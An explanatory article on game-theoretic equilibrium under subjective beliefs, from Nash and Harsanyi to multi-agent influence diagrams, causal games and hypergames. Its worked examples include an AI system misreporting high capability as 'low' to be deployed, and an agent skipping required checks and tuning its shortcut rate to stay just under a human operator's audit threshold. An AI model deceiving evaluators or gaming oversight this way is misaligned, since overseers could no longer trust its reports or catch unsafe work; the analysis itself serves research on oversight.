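# Equilibrium concepts for AI agents with subjective beliefs

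## What do games, beliefs and equilibrium mean here?

In game theory, an equilibrium concept is a criterion for deciding which combinations of behaviour by several decision-makers count as stable or reasonable. The best-known is the Nash equilibrium, in which no participant could do better by changing only its own behaviour. Theorists usually apply it on the assumption that all participants know what situation they are in. In equilibrium concepts with subjective beliefs, each participant instead acts on its own beliefs about the situation and the other participants, and those beliefs may be wrong.

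An AI agent that plans ahead has to predict the people and programs it deals with, and they are often predicting it too. *Higher-Order Belief in Incomplete Information MAIDs* (Foxabbott, Subramani and Ward, 2025) describes a small example called the evaluation game. A human tests whether an AI system reports its capabilities honestly, while the system believes that the human is looking for dangerous capabilities. Both may plan sensibly, but for different games. The terms for describing such cases come from the simpler case in which everyone agrees about the game.

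### Payoffs, policies and best responses

A game has players (also called agents), a set of actions for each player, and a utility for each player in every outcome. Utility is a number that measures how much the player wants that outcome. In the game called Chicken, for example, two drivers meet at a narrow bridge and each must either yield or go. The utilities below come from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2001), with the row driver's listed first in each cell.

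| | Column yields | Column goes |
|---|---|---|
| **Row yields** | 3, 3 | 2, 4 |
| **Row goes** | 4, 2 | 0, 0 |

A policy (economists usually say "strategy") is a rule that gives a player an action, or a probability for each action, for everything the player might have observed. In Chicken, neither driver observes anything before moving, so a policy is a choice between yielding and going, or a probability of each. A policy is pure if it picks one action for certain and mixed if it randomises.

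Expected utility is the average of the possible utilities, weighted by their probabilities. Suppose Row thinks that Column will yield with probability α. Yielding then gives Row an expected utility of 3α + 2(1 − α) = 2 + α, and going gives 4α. Yielding is better if α is below 2/3, going is better if α is above 2/3, and the two are equal at 2/3. A best response is a policy that maximises an agent's expected utility, given what it believes the others do. Row's best response therefore depends on α, which is not in the payoff table.

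A Nash equilibrium is a set of policies, one for each player, in which each policy is a best response to the other players' actual policies. Chicken has three Nash equilibria. In two, one driver goes and the other yields. In the third, each driver yields with probability 2/3, so each is indifferent between the two actions and has an expected utility of 8/3. Mutual yielding is not an equilibrium, because either driver could raise her payoff from 3 to 4 by going.

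Nash (1950), in *Equilibrium Points in n-Person Games*, proved that every game with finitely many players and pure policies has at least one equilibrium if players may randomise. The proof starts from a map that takes any combination of policies to the set of best responses to it. This set is convex, because a mixture of two best responses is itself a best response. The map also has a closed graph, a continuity property, because expected payoffs vary continuously with the probabilities. Kakutani's fixed-point theorem then guarantees that some combination belongs to its own set of best responses, which makes it an equilibrium. Nash also pointed out that all equilibria give a player the same expected payoff in two-player games of pure conflict, but not necessarily in other games. In Chicken, Row gets 4, 2 or 8/3 depending on the equilibrium, and the drivers cannot use the theorem to tell which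 one they are in.

### Common knowledge

Common knowledge is the traditional candidate for what makes Row's α match what Column actually does. A fact is common knowledge if everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. This is much stronger than everyone knowing it. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, every student in a class has heard that the instructor will be late, but each may think she is the only one who has heard. The fact becomes common knowledge once one student says it aloud.

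Beliefs about other people's beliefs can change behaviour. Suppose two diners have sauce on their faces, and each can see only the other's face. The cook announces that at least one person is messy and that he will keep ringing a bell until everyone who is messy has wiped their face. Both diners already knew that someone was messy, and neither moves at the first ring. Each then reasons that if her own face were clean, the other diner would have realised that she was the messy one and wiped her face at the first ring. So at the second ring, both wipe their faces. Neither could have made this inference without the announcement.

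Common knowledge of rationality likewise means that every player maximises expected utility, every player knows this, and so on. Even with common knowledge of the payoffs, this does not guarantee a Nash equilibrium. In Chicken, for example, it rules out nothing. Both drivers may go and get 0, because each may think the other is more than 2/3 likely to yield while still regarding the other as rational. Game theorists call a policy rationalizable if it is consistent with these assumptions. Bernheim and Pearce introduced the concept independently in 1984.

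To get from there to Nash equilibrium, the players must also know something about each other's beliefs. Brandenburger and Dekel showed in 1988 that if two players' probabilities about each other's actions are common knowledge, then their rationality is common knowledge exactly when those probabilities form a Nash equilibrium. Common knowledge of these probabilities is a strong assumption for two strangers at a bridge, or for two programs whose developers have never met.

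### When players do not know the game

So far the drivers have known each other's payoffs. Game theory distinguishes two ways a player can lack information. A player has imperfect information when she has not seen some earlier move, including a move of chance. For example, a poker player cannot see her opponent's cards, but she knows the deck and the rules. A player has incomplete information when she does not know the game itself, such as what the other player wants or can do.

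*Games with Incomplete Information Played by "Bayesian" Players, I-III. Part I* (Harsanyi, 1967) gave the standard treatment of the second problem. It lists three things that players may not know: which physical outcome follows from a combination of policies, how much each player values the outcomes, and which policies each player can use. All three reduce to ignorance about payoffs. For example, an unavailable policy can be modelled as an available one with a disastrous payoff.

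Harsanyi thought the real obstacle was a regress. If player 1 does not know player 2's payoffs, she needs a probability distribution over them, another over what player 2 believes about her own payoffs, then one over what player 2 believes about that belief, and so on. This sequence is called a belief hierarchy. With n players, each needs n − 1 expectations at the first level and (n − 1)² at the second. Harsanyi noted that the mathematics can be made rigorous, but the resulting models are extremely cumbersome.

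Harsanyi dealt with incomplete information by turning it into imperfect information. He put all of a player's private information, including her beliefs about the others, into a single variable, her type. A fictitious lottery at the start of the game draws every player's type from one joint probability distribution, called the common prior. All players know this distribution, but each sees only her own type. In Harsanyi's example of two competing firms, a firm's type covers its costs, its finances and how much it has found out about its rival. The result is an ordinary game with a chance move that the players only partly observe, so existing game theory applies to it.

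Write $t_i$ for player i's type and $t_{-i}$ for the types of the others. A player who learns her type updates the common prior $p$ by the usual rule for conditional probability:

$$p(t_{-i}\mid t_i)=\frac{p(t_i,t_{-i})}{\sum_{t'_{-i}}p(t_i,t'_{-i})}$$

If the others follow the policies $\pi^{-i}$, the expected utility of action $a_i$ for that type is

$$EU_i(a_i\mid t_i)=\sum_{t_{-i}}p(t_{-i}\mid t_i)\sum_{a_{-i}}\pi^{-i}(a_{-i}\mid t_{-i})\,u_i(a_i,a_{-i},t_i,t_{-i})$$

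The inner sum averages over the other players' actions given their types, and the outer sum averages over those types. In a Bayesian equilibrium, every type of every player best-responds in this sense. Harsanyi showed in Part II of his work that the Nash equilibria of the game with the lottery correspond to the Bayesian equilibria of the original game.

The AI system's view of the evaluation game can serve as an example, assuming for now that the human shares it. The system has two possible types, high capability with probability 0.1 and low capability with probability 0.9. It knows its type and reports "high" or "low". The human sees only the report and decides whether to deploy the system. The system gets 1 if deployed and −1 if not. The human gets 0 for not deploying, 1 for deploying a low-capability system and −5 for deploying a high-capability one.

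Suppose that both types report "low" and that the human deploys after "low" and refuses after "high". The report then carries no information, so the human still puts 0.1 on high capability. Deploying is worth 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−5) = 0.4, which is better than the 0 from refusing. Either type gets 1 from reporting "low" and would get −1 from reporting "high". Neither player gains by changing strategy alone, so this is a Bayesian equilibrium. Honest reporting by both types is not an equilibrium, because the human would refuse the high type, which could then do better by reporting "low".

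The result depends on the prior. If high capability has probability q, deploying after an uninformative report has expected value (1 − q) − 5q = 1 − 6q, which is negative when q exceeds 1/6. The same human would therefore refuse to deploy if q were 0.2.

Harsanyi's device requires what he called consistency, which means that every type's beliefs can be derived by conditioning a single joint distribution. Players who form their beliefs separately may not meet this condition. In Part III, Harsanyi recommended that analysts use a consistent model unless they have special reasons not to, and he extended the theory to inconsistent games for those exceptions. Reinhard Selten proposed one of the extensions, which treats each type as a separate player, so that a type's beliefs need not come from a shared distribution.

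Even when the players' beliefs are consistent, it can be unclear whose model the game is. Harsanyi described the original game from one player's point of view, and he said explicitly that the lottery game may be equivalent to it for that player but not for the others. A similar question remains when each player has her own prior. *General Bayesian Games and Equilibrium* (Battigalli, 2023) derives each type's belief from that player's own prior, but informally assumes that the whole situation is commonly known, or at least true and commonly believed. The players may disagree about how likely the types are, but each knows what the others think and they all consider the same list of types.

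### Games drawn as diagrams

AI researchers often represent games as graphs. An influence diagram represents a single agent's decision problem, and *Multi-Agent Influence Diagrams for Representing and Solving Games* (Koller and Milch, 2001; journal version 2003) extends it to several agents. A multi-agent influence diagram, or MAID, has three kinds of variable. Chance variables, drawn as ovals, represent features of the world that no agent chooses. Each decision variable, drawn as a rectangle, belongs to an agent, who chooses its value. Utility variables, drawn as diamonds, represent the agents' payoffs.

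An arrow into a chance or utility variable means that its value depends on the variable at the arrow's tail. An arrow into a decision is an information link, which means that the agent knows the value at the tail when it decides and can let its choice depend on that value. In Koller and Milch's example, Alice may poison her neighbour Bob's tree to improve the view from a patio she is thinking of building. Bob cannot see whether she has poisoned the tree, but he can see whether it is sick when he decides whether to call a tree doctor. The diagram therefore has an information link to Bob's decision from the tree's sickness, but not from Alice's act of poisoning.

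Multi-agent influence diagrams represent private information by omitting a link between a variable and an agent's decision. *Equilibrium Refinements for Multi-Agent Influence Diagrams* (Hammond, Fox and colleagues, 2021) describes a hiring algorithm that can observe whether an applicant went to university but not whether she is hard-working. Her temperament, or her type in Harsanyi's terms, is a chance variable with a link to her own decision but not to the algorithm's.

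A MAID on its own does not yet give probabilities for everything, because the decisions are blank. For every chance or utility variable the modeller specifies how its value depends on its parents, the variables with arrows into it. Each agent's policy then supplies the same kind of table for its own decisions. If $pa_V$ stands for the values of the parents of V, the policies $\pi$ complete the joint distribution:

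$$\Pr{}^{\pi}(v)=\prod_{V\ \text{not a decision}}\Pr(v\mid pa_V)\ \times\prod_{D\ \text{a decision}}\pi_D(d\mid pa_D)$$

Once a rule is specified for every decision, the diagram is an ordinary Bayesian network, a graph that encodes a probability distribution. An agent's expected utility is the expected sum of its utility variables, and the usual definitions of best response and Nash equilibrium apply.

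For the two-type example, with capability c, report r and deployment decision d, the product is P(c) × π(r | c) × π(d | r), omitting the utilities, which c and d determine. Under the equilibrium policies, both types report "low" and the human deploys them, so only two combinations have positive probability, one with a low-capability system (0.9) and one with a high-capability system (0.1). Weighting the human's utilities of 1 and −5 by these probabilities gives 0.4 again. Replacing π(r | c) and keeping the other factors fixed shows what a different reporting policy would do.

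A MAID can also be much smaller than the equivalent game tree. Koller and Milch describe n landowners who build one after another along a new road. Each has private information about his own plot and can see only the plots just behind him. The MAID for this game grows in proportion to n, while the game tree grows exponentially. For games whose trees are naturally lopsided, the tree can be smaller than the MAID.

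### What the word "subjective" adds

All of this assumes that there is one game, whether it is written as a table or a diagram, and that the game is common knowledge among the players. When something is hidden, such as a player's type, the players' beliefs about it usually come from one shared prior. Foxabbott and colleagues observe that using a MAID normally means assuming that everyone knows it describes reality. Their incomplete-information MAIDs drop this assumption by allowing several diagrams at once.

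An agent with subjective beliefs still maximises expected utility, but it does so using its subjective model, which is the game or environment as it believes it to be, and its forecast of the others' policies. In a Nash equilibrium, the model and the forecast are both correct. If either is wrong, an agent can reason correctly and still do badly. Suppose the AI system is sure that the human assigns probability 0.1 to high capability, when she actually assigns 0.2 and also expects both types to report "low". The system reports "low" and expects to be deployed. Deployment is then worth −0.2 to the human, so she refuses and the system gets −1.

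A modeller who allows such errors has to say how closely an agent's model must match reality. If no match is required, best response excludes almost nothing. In Chicken, for example, each action is a best response to some belief about the other driver, so any of the four outcomes can occur. If the match must be complete, only Nash equilibria remain. One intermediate requirement is that the agent's model agree with everything the agent observes, but it can be wrong about the rest.

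## Why can a planning agent not treat other agents as part of its environment?

A planning agent compares actions by predicting what each would lead to, and its predictions can be wrong if it relies on records of what usually accompanies an action. Suppose an AI agent does routine jobs for a company and can skip a required check on any of them. A human operator audits some of the jobs. If the agent has mostly skipped the check on urgent jobs, and the operator rarely audits those, the logs will show few audits of jobs where the agent skipped it. But skipping the check on an ordinary job would not make an audit any less likely.

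To predict the effect of an action, the agent needs a causal model. A common kind is a causal Bayesian network, which is a Bayesian network whose arrows run from causes to effects. An intervention, written do(X = x), sets the variable X to the value x from outside the system. The network predicts the result by dropping the factor for X from the joint distribution and keeping all the others:

$$\Pr(v\mid do(X=x))=\prod_{V\neq X}\Pr(v\mid pa_V)\qquad\text{for every } v \text{ in which } X=x$$

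A planning agent treats its own action as an intervention. It calculates each action's expected utility without the factor that describes how it has chosen in the past, then picks the action with the highest expected utility. In the example, this removes the link between urgency and shortcuts, so the low audit rate on urgent jobs no longer makes shortcuts look safe on other jobs.

The formula assumes that the other factors stay the same whatever the agent does. This holds for a bridge, which does not get weaker because a driver plans to cross it. But an operator may audit more if she expects the agent to take shortcuts.

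### Why capable agents need a model of the world

Several theorems show that an agent must learn a model of its environment to do well on a wide enough range of tasks, even if nobody built one in. Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, consider an agent that makes one decision in an environment described by a causal Bayesian network. They intervene on the environment's variables and tell the agent what has changed, but do not let it retrain. For almost all such tasks, one can reconstruct the causal graph and the probabilities of every variable that influences the agent's utility from its optimal policies under all mixtures of these interventions. If the agent's expected utility is slightly below optimal, the errors in the reconstruction grow in proportion to the shortfall, and weak causal links may be missing.

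The proof mixes interventions in different proportions and finds where the optimal action switches. Two actions are equally good at each switching point, which constrains the environment's probabilities, and enough of these points determine all of them. Richens and Everitt give the example of a doctor who moves to a ward where the patients have already received some treatment. She can choose well there without experimenting only if she knows how the treatment affects diseases and how the diseases cause symptoms.

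The theorem requires that the best policy depend on the environment, and that the decision not affect utility by changing the environment. The second condition fits a classifier but not a robot. Richens and Everitt expected that they could drop it, and *A Unifying Perspective on Causal World Models* (2026) cites a later paper whose title describes such an extension.

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, study agents whose actions do change the environment. The environment has finitely many states, the agent sees the current state in full, and it can get from any state to any other. Action a in state s leads to state s′ with probability P, and these probabilities never change. The agent receives goals made up of as many as n steps, and it achieves each goal with at least 1 − δ times the best possible probability. Its policy then determines an estimate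 of every P, with an error of at most

$$\left|\hat P-P\right|\le\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

For P = 0.2 and n = 101, the bound is about 0.057 for a perfect agent and 0.08 for one that succeeds half as often. The bound is uninformative for n = 1, and Richens and colleagues prove that an agent can optimally control immediate outcomes with a policy that reveals nothing about the probabilities.

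An agent's model can be extracted by offering the agent a choice between two incompatible goals. In *What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026), the agent bets on whether a transition will happen at most k times in n attempts, or more often. If the probability is 0.2 and there are ten attempts, the better bet is "more often" for k = 0 or 1 and "at most k" from k = 2 upwards, so the point where the agent switches reveals the probability. Nayebi extends the result to agents that randomise and do well only on average, and shows that agents that see only part of their environment need a memory that separates histories with different likely futures.

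These theorems establish that the agent's policy contains a model, but not that the agent uses it to plan. They also establish little about other agents. Richens and colleagues assume that the rules of the environment are fixed, as does Nayebi. Richens and Everitt allow changes, but each intervention changes particular variables and leaves the rest of the causal process unchanged. They note that many methods for discovering causal structure assume independent mechanisms, meaning that changing one part of the process does not change how another part works. They add that this amounts to assuming that no agents helped produce the data. An agent could therefore model an operator's current audit rule accurately without knowing what she would do if the agent's policy changed.

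### The audit game

Suppose the shortcut gives the agent a utility of 1 if the operator does not audit the job and −3 if she does. An audit lowers the operator's utility by 1 but prevents the loss of 4 that she would otherwise suffer from a shortcut. She decides which jobs to audit without seeing which involve shortcuts. Each cell lists the agent's utility first.

| | Operator audits | Operator does not audit |
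|---|---|---|
| **Agent takes the shortcut** | −3, −1 | 1, −4 |
| **Agent does the full check** | 0, −1 | 0, 0 |

In the logs, the operator audited 20% of jobs at random. The shortcut therefore seems to be worth 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × (−3) = 0.2, which is better than 0. An agent that treats the audit rate as a fixed feature of its environment will always take it. An operator who foresees this policy expects to lose 4 per job if she doesn't audit and 1 per job if she does, so she audits every job and the agent gets −3 each time. The agent read the logs correctly, but the audit rate depended on what the operator expected the agent to do.

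### Interventions before and after policies are chosen

*Reasoning about Causality in Games* (Hammond, Fox et al., 2023) introduces causal games, which can represent both predictions, 0.2 and −3. A causal game is a MAID whose arrows represent causes, whatever policies the agents choose. A post-policy intervention takes place after the agents have settled on their policies, so nobody adapts to it. If the agent takes the shortcut on one job while the operator keeps to her 20% rule, its expected utility is 0.2. With a pre-policy intervention, the other agents know about it when they choose their policies. If the agent commits to always taking the shortcut and the operator knows this, its expected utility is −3. The two interventions differ in what the agents know when they choose their policies, not in the order of moves within the game.

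Adaptation by others can also help. Hammond and colleagues show this with the earlier hiring example, in which the firm sees an applicant's education but not her temperament. Half of the applicants are hard-working and half are lazy. A job adds 5 to an applicant's utility, and university subtracts 1 if she is hard-working and 2 if she is lazy. The firm gets 3 for hiring a hard-working applicant, −2 for hiring a lazy one, −1 for rejecting a hard-working one and 0 for rejecting a lazy one. Suppose someone forces every applicant to go to university. If the firm sets its hiring rule without knowing this, an applicant's expected utility can be as low as −1.5, because there is an equilibrium in which, without the intervention, nobody goes to university and the firm would reject anyone who did. If the firm does know, it hires everyone, because a degree now carries no information and hiring everyone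 gives it 0.5 on average, compared with −0.5 for rejecting everyone. An applicant's expected utility is then 5 − 1.5 = 3.5.

Some agents may know about a change while others do not. For example, the overall effect of a disruption at one firm in a supply chain depends on how the other firms adapt and on whether each of them knows about it (Fox, 2024, *Causality and Strategic Reasoning*). *Characterising Interventions in Causal Games* (2024) extends the framework to such cases by letting each agent respond only to the interventions it can see.

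### Drawing how policies depend on each other

An ordinary MAID does not show that one agent's policy depends on another's. Hammond and colleagues represent this dependence by mechanising the diagram, which gives every variable an extra parent called a mechanism variable. For a chance or utility variable, the mechanism variable holds the table that relates that variable to its other parents. For a decision, it holds the agent's decision rule. Arrows between the mechanism variables show what each agent takes into account when it chooses its rule. In the audit game, one arrow runs from the agent's rule to the operator's and another runs back, so the mechanised diagram can contain loops, unlike the original MAID.

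Each decision rule also has a rationality relation, which lists the rules that the agent might choose given everything it takes into account. If the operator best-responds, she audits every job when the shortcut rate is above 25% and none when it is below. At exactly 25% she is indifferent, so the relation allows any audit rate. A rational outcome is a combination of policies that satisfies all the relations. When every agent makes one decision and best-responds, the rational outcomes are the Nash equilibria. Other relations can describe agents that settle for a nearly optimal policy.

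In this notation, a post-policy intervention sets an ordinary variable, such as whether the agent takes the shortcut on a particular job. A pre-policy intervention changes a mechanism variable, which can affect the other agents' rules through the arrows. A game may have several rational outcomes, so the answer to a causal question is generally a set of predictions, one for each outcome.

Hammond and colleagues apply this to a proposal by the UK's Financial Conduct Authority to stop home insurers from charging existing customers more than new ones. They model two insurers, one of which starts with 60% of the customers. They assume that 28% of customers never switch and that switching costs the rest £38. Without the ban, new customers pay £206 and renewing customers £244. The regulator expected the ban to lower renewal prices. But in the model, the insurers know about the ban when they set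 their prices, and the larger one charges all its customers £288 while the smaller one charges £250. Customers end up about £29 worse off on average, because both insurers would rather exploit the customers they have than compete for new ones. If the regulator also removes switching costs, the price falls to £224 and customers end up £20 better off than without the ban. The modelled market is very simplified, but it shows how a policy can backfire when firms adapt to it.

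### The regress of mutual prediction

In the audit game, the agent might try to solve its problem by thinking one step further. It expects the operator to audit every job if it always takes the shortcut, so it decides never to take it. But if the operator foresees this, she has no reason to audit. If the agent foresees that in turn, it should take the shortcut after all, and then she should audit again. Each step is a best response to the one before, but after four steps the reasoning is back where it started. Thinking for longer does not help, because the agent's choice still depends on where it stops.

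In *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025) treat consistent mutual prediction as a central problem for agents that learn alongside one another. Their solution is for each agent to predict its own actions as well as those of the other agents.

An equilibrium condition applies to all the policies at once. Let s be the agent's shortcut rate and a the operator's audit rate. The shortcut is worth (1 − a) − 3a = 1 − 4a to the agent. If a is below 1/4, the agent always takes the shortcut, and the operator should then audit everything. If a is above 1/4, the agent never takes it, and she should audit nothing. Neither case is consistent, so a must be 1/4. The operator is willing to audit only some jobs if auditing and not auditing give her the same expected utility, which means that 4s = 1. The only equilibrium therefore has both rates at 25%, with an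 average utility of 0 for the agent and −1 for the operator.

At this point, each side can predict the other's rate exactly and still have no reason to change its own. The agent's rate is 25% because any other rate would give the operator a reason to change hers. The agent's own payoffs do not fix that rate, since it is indifferent between the shortcut and the full check. The condition identifies a consistent pair of policies but not how the two sides would reach it, and learning agents do not always reach it.

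### When a learned model of the others is enough

With enough data, an agent can sometimes treat the operator as part of its environment and learn to predict her, including how she reacts, without any game theory. For example, if company rules fix the audit rate at 20% whatever the agent does, the agent can learn all it needs to know from the logs, and its best response is always to take the shortcut.

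A large population can have a similar effect. Suppose the operator sets a single audit rate for 1,000 agents based on their average shortcut rate. One agent that switches from never taking the shortcut to always taking it moves the average by 0.1 percentage points. Unless the average was already very close to 25%, this does not change the operator's best response, so the agent can take the audit rate as given. It can no longer do so if all 1,000 agents run the same program and learn from the same logs, because they may all switch together and move the average from 0 to 100%.

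Opponents that learn are harder to predict. Meulemans and colleagues point out that standard reinforcement learning improves a policy using past data, which works if the environment is stationary, meaning that its rules do not change over time. Other learners make the environment non-stationary because their policies change while the agent is learning. Suppose that the agent and the operator each best-respond every month to the other's behavior in the previous month, starting from a month in which the agent always took the shortcut and the operator audited 20% of jobs.

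| Month | Agent | Operator | Agent's utility per job |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Always takes the shortcut | Audits everything | −3 |
| 3 | Never takes the shortcut | Audits everything | 0 |
| 4 | Never takes the shortcut | Audits nothing | 0 |
| 5 | Always takes the shortcut | Audits nothing | 1 |

Month 6 is the same as month 2, so the cycle repeats. The agent averages −0.5 per job, which is worse than the 0 it could get by never taking the shortcut. More data of the same kind would not help, because the logged audit rate averages 50% over each full cycle, while the actual rate in any month is either 0 or 100%.

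The agent could do better by modelling how the operator responds, not just her past audits. Suppose she audits everything once the shortcut rate reaches 25% and nothing below that. An agent that knows this can take the shortcut on 24% of jobs and earn 0.24 per job on average. Some multi-agent learning methods similarly estimate how an agent's actions will affect what the others learn. Meulemans and colleagues object that these methods often implicitly assume the other agents are not doing the same.

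The operator could also do the same to the agent. If she commits to auditing 26% of jobs and the agent knows it, the shortcut is worth 1 − 4 × 0.26 = −0.04 to the agent, so it stops taking the shortcut. She then loses 0.26 per job to auditing, compared with 0.96 when the agent takes the shortcut on 24% of jobs and she never audits. Each side does well if it sets its policy first and the other reacts, but they cannot both go first. If both try, each wrongly models the other as reacting to its policy.

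Reasoning about the equilibrium avoids this problem, but it requires the agent to know the operator's payoffs. Hammond and colleagues make the usual assumption that everyone in a causal game knows the game, and they leave aside the complications of dropping it. Suppose the agent wrongly believes that an audit saves the operator only 2. It then calculates that she is indifferent between auditing and not auditing when it takes the shortcut on half of the jobs, and it expects an average utility of 0 from doing so. But 50% is well above the shortcut rate at which auditing becomes worthwhile for the real operator. If she foresees that rate, she audits every job, and the agent's average utility is −1.5 per job.

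## How can a game be described when its players disagree about it?

When an agent misjudges what an audit is worth, it and the operator have different payoff tables in mind, and a single table cannot show both. The evaluation game is harder to describe because the AI system is wrong about both what the human can see and what she wants.

### The evaluation game in full

The two-type game described earlier is the AI system's view of the evaluation game by Foxabbott and colleagues. The true game has the same moves, the same payoffs for the system, and the same 0.1 probability of high capability, but it differs on the human's side.

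| | True game | Game the AI system has in mind |
|---|---|---|
| **What the human sees** | Capability and report | Report only |
| **Her utility if she does not deploy** | 0 | 0 |
| **Her utility if she deploys** | 1 if the report is honest, −5 if it is not | 1 if capability is low, −5 if it is high |

In the game the system believes it is playing, it benefits from reporting "low" even if its capability is high. In the true game, the human can check the report against the capability, so if she deploys only honest systems, the system's best response is to be honest. The misunderstanding matters only when capability is high, because a low-capability system has reason to report "low" in both games.

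The two games have different arrows as well as different numbers when drawn as MAIDs. The true diagram has an information link from the system's capability to the human's decision, and her utility depends on the report. The system's diagram has neither the link nor the dependence.

### Diagrams that refer to one another

An incomplete-information MAID, or II-MAID, extends a MAID by specifying each agent's beliefs about which diagram is correct. The modeller starts with a list of subjective MAIDs. Each one contains an ordinary MAID and, for every agent, a probability distribution over the whole list. The modeller then marks one entry, S\*, as correct. Foxabbott and colleagues note that S\* can also represent the modeller's own opinion of the situation.

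Let $M^H$ be the true diagram and $M^A$ the one the AI system has in mind. The evaluation game needs two subjective MAIDs:

$$S^H=\big(M^H;\ \text{human certain of } S^H,\ \text{AI certain of } S^A\big)$$

$$S^A=\big(M^A;\ \text{human certain of } S^A,\ \text{AI certain of } S^A\big)$$

$S^H$ is the correct one. The human is certain of $S^A$ in the second line because the system thinks she shares its view of the game.

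The distributions must satisfy a coherence condition. If $P_i^S$ is agent i's distribution in the subjective MAID S, then

$$P_i^{S}\big(\{S' : P_i^{S'}=P_i^{S}\}\big)=1$$

Agents must know their own beliefs, meaning that an agent gives positive probability only to subjective MAIDs in which it believes what it actually believes. The AI system meets this condition because it is certain of $S^A$ in both entries. It would fail if the second entry described it as certain of $S^H$, because it would be certain of a model in which its beliefs differed from its actual ones.

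An agent can still be unsure what the others believe. Suppose the human thinks there is a 30% chance that the system understands the true game. The modeller can replace $S^H$ with two entries that both contain $M^H$. In $S^1$ the system is certain of $S^A$, and in $S^2$ it is certain of $S^2$. In both entries the human assigns 0.7 to $S^1$ and 0.3 to $S^2$, so she is unsure about the system's beliefs but not her own.

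Because the entries refer to each other, a short list can encode an infinite belief hierarchy. The chain for what the human thinks the system believes starts at $S^H$. The human's belief leads back to $S^H$, and the system's belief then leads to $S^A$. One more step gives what she thinks the system thinks she believes, and that step stays at $S^A$. Longer chains work the same way, and any chain that reaches $S^A$ stays there. The four beliefs in the two entries determine all 1,024 chains of ten steps.

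Some hierarchies of beliefs do not fit into a finite list. Mertens and Zamir's *Formulation of Bayesian Analysis for Games with Incomplete Information* gave a formal model of Harsanyi's infinite hierarchies, but also showed that a game with finitely many states of the world can approximate any game of this kind.

Policies in an II-MAID must cover situations that an agent considers impossible. The human's policy covers the four combinations of capability and report in the true game and the two possible reports in the system's version. She is sure that she will never have to decide from the report alone, but the system expects her to, and its forecast depends on what her policy prescribes there. The system sees the same thing in either game, so its own policy covers only its two possible capabilities, and nothing it observes before reporting can reveal its mistake.

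An agent evaluates a combination of policies π by averaging over the entries it considers possible:

$$EU_i(\pi)=\sum_{S}P_i^{S^*}(S)\;EU_i\big(\pi\ \text{in}\ M^S\big)$$

The AI system puts all its weight on $S^A$. If the human's policy in $M^A$ is to deploy after "low", the system expects a utility of 1 from always reporting "low", whatever her policy is in the true game.

### Translation into game trees

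Game theorists usually represent a game with several moves as a tree, called an extensive-form game, in which each node is a move by a player or by chance. To model incomplete information, Foxabbott and colleagues adapt a framework from a textbook by Maschler, Solan and Zamir. In this framework, a state of the world consists of a game tree and each player's beliefs, which are a distribution over states of the world. This framework has the same structure as a list of subjective MAIDs, with trees in place of diagrams.

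Foxabbott and colleagues prove that an II-MAID can be converted into such a set of trees, and vice versa, without changing the strategic situation. The conversion turns each diagram into a tree, copies the probabilities, and matches policies with strategies in the trees so that each agent expects the same utility from both. Policies that differ only in situations an agent considers impossible may count as the same. Since best responses depend only on expected utilities, the Nash equilibria carry over.

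Results about trees therefore also apply to II-MAIDs. Kakutani's theorem guarantees a Nash equilibrium in the trees if there are finitely many states and actions and the players never forget what they have seen or done. An II-MAID that meets the same conditions also has a Nash equilibrium, even without a common prior. However, Foxabbott and colleagues argue that this equilibrium is often not a sensible prediction.

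The equivalence holds only for the stage at which the players already have their beliefs. Harsanyi's model also has an earlier stage, in which a lottery draws the players' types. Without a common prior there is no distribution to draw from, so II-MAIDs omit that stage, and Bayesian equilibria defined on it do not apply to II-MAIDs.

The theorem also implies that trees can describe any disagreement that II-MAIDs can, but II-MAIDs make the disagreement easier to see. The missing information link in $M^A$ shows at once what the AI system is wrong about, whereas in the trees a reader has to compare which nodes the human can tell apart. This advantage applies to the individual diagrams. Foxabbott and colleagues do not define a graph of the II-MAID as a whole, and none is needed.

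### Hypergames

In 1977, Bennett proposed a less numerical approach called a hypergame, which is a collection of the games that the players each believe they are playing. *A Survey on Hypergame Theory* (Trencsenyi, Mensfelt and Stathis, 2025) defines each player's game by a set of players, their actions, and their preferences over the outcomes. All three can differ between players' games. Preferences are usually rankings, because precise utilities are hard to assign in real conflicts.

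Trencsenyi and colleagues describe a game of rock-paper-scissors between one player who knows the whole game and another who does not know that scissors exists. They give the second player a preference for ties, but the example is easier to follow under the ordinary rules, where a player who knows only rock and paper should always play paper because it beats rock and ties with itself.

The outcome depends on the level of the hypergame. At the first level, neither player realises that their games differ. The first player randomises equally over the three actions, and both average 0 if a win is worth 1 and a loss −1. At the second level, at least one player knows that the other may see a different game. If the first player knows that the second has never heard of scissors, she plays scissors and wins every time. Hypergame theorists call this outcome a strategic surprise, because it was not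 in the second player's game. At the third level, a player also has a view of what another believes about someone's game. If the second player does know about scissors, and knows that the first player thinks he does not, he expects her to play scissors and plays rock.

These levels describe who believes what, but not how strongly. Vane's hypergame normal form adds probabilities, from one player's point of view. In the survey's rock-paper-scissors example, a player gives probability 0.5 to an opponent who chooses equally between rock and paper, 0.25 to one who plays with the frequencies found in online games, and 0.25 to one who randomises equally over all three actions. She therefore expects rock 41.5% of the time, paper 42.0% and scissors 16.5%, so playing paper earns her about 0.25 per round on average. A parameter g, the fear of being outguessed, is the weight she puts on the worst case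 instead of this average. The worst case for paper is a loss of 1. Equal randomisation averages 0 against any opponent, so paper is the better choice only if g is below about 0.2.

For a revised version of the survey, Trencsenyi and colleagues searched for "hypergame theory" in April 2026 and found 380 works. They kept 49 in which a hypergame informs how an agent reasons or acts. Of these, 36 use nested games like those above, 11 use Vane's form, and two combine them. Cybersecurity is the largest field, since defenders often want an attacker to misperceive the network, for example by mistaking a decoy for a real machine. Only three studies specify the agent's architecture, and practical systems often simplify the nested levels. One group of co-authors wrote 11 of the 49 studies, so fewer research groups use the method than a reader might expect from the total.

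### Interactive POMDPs, networks of diagrams and unawareness

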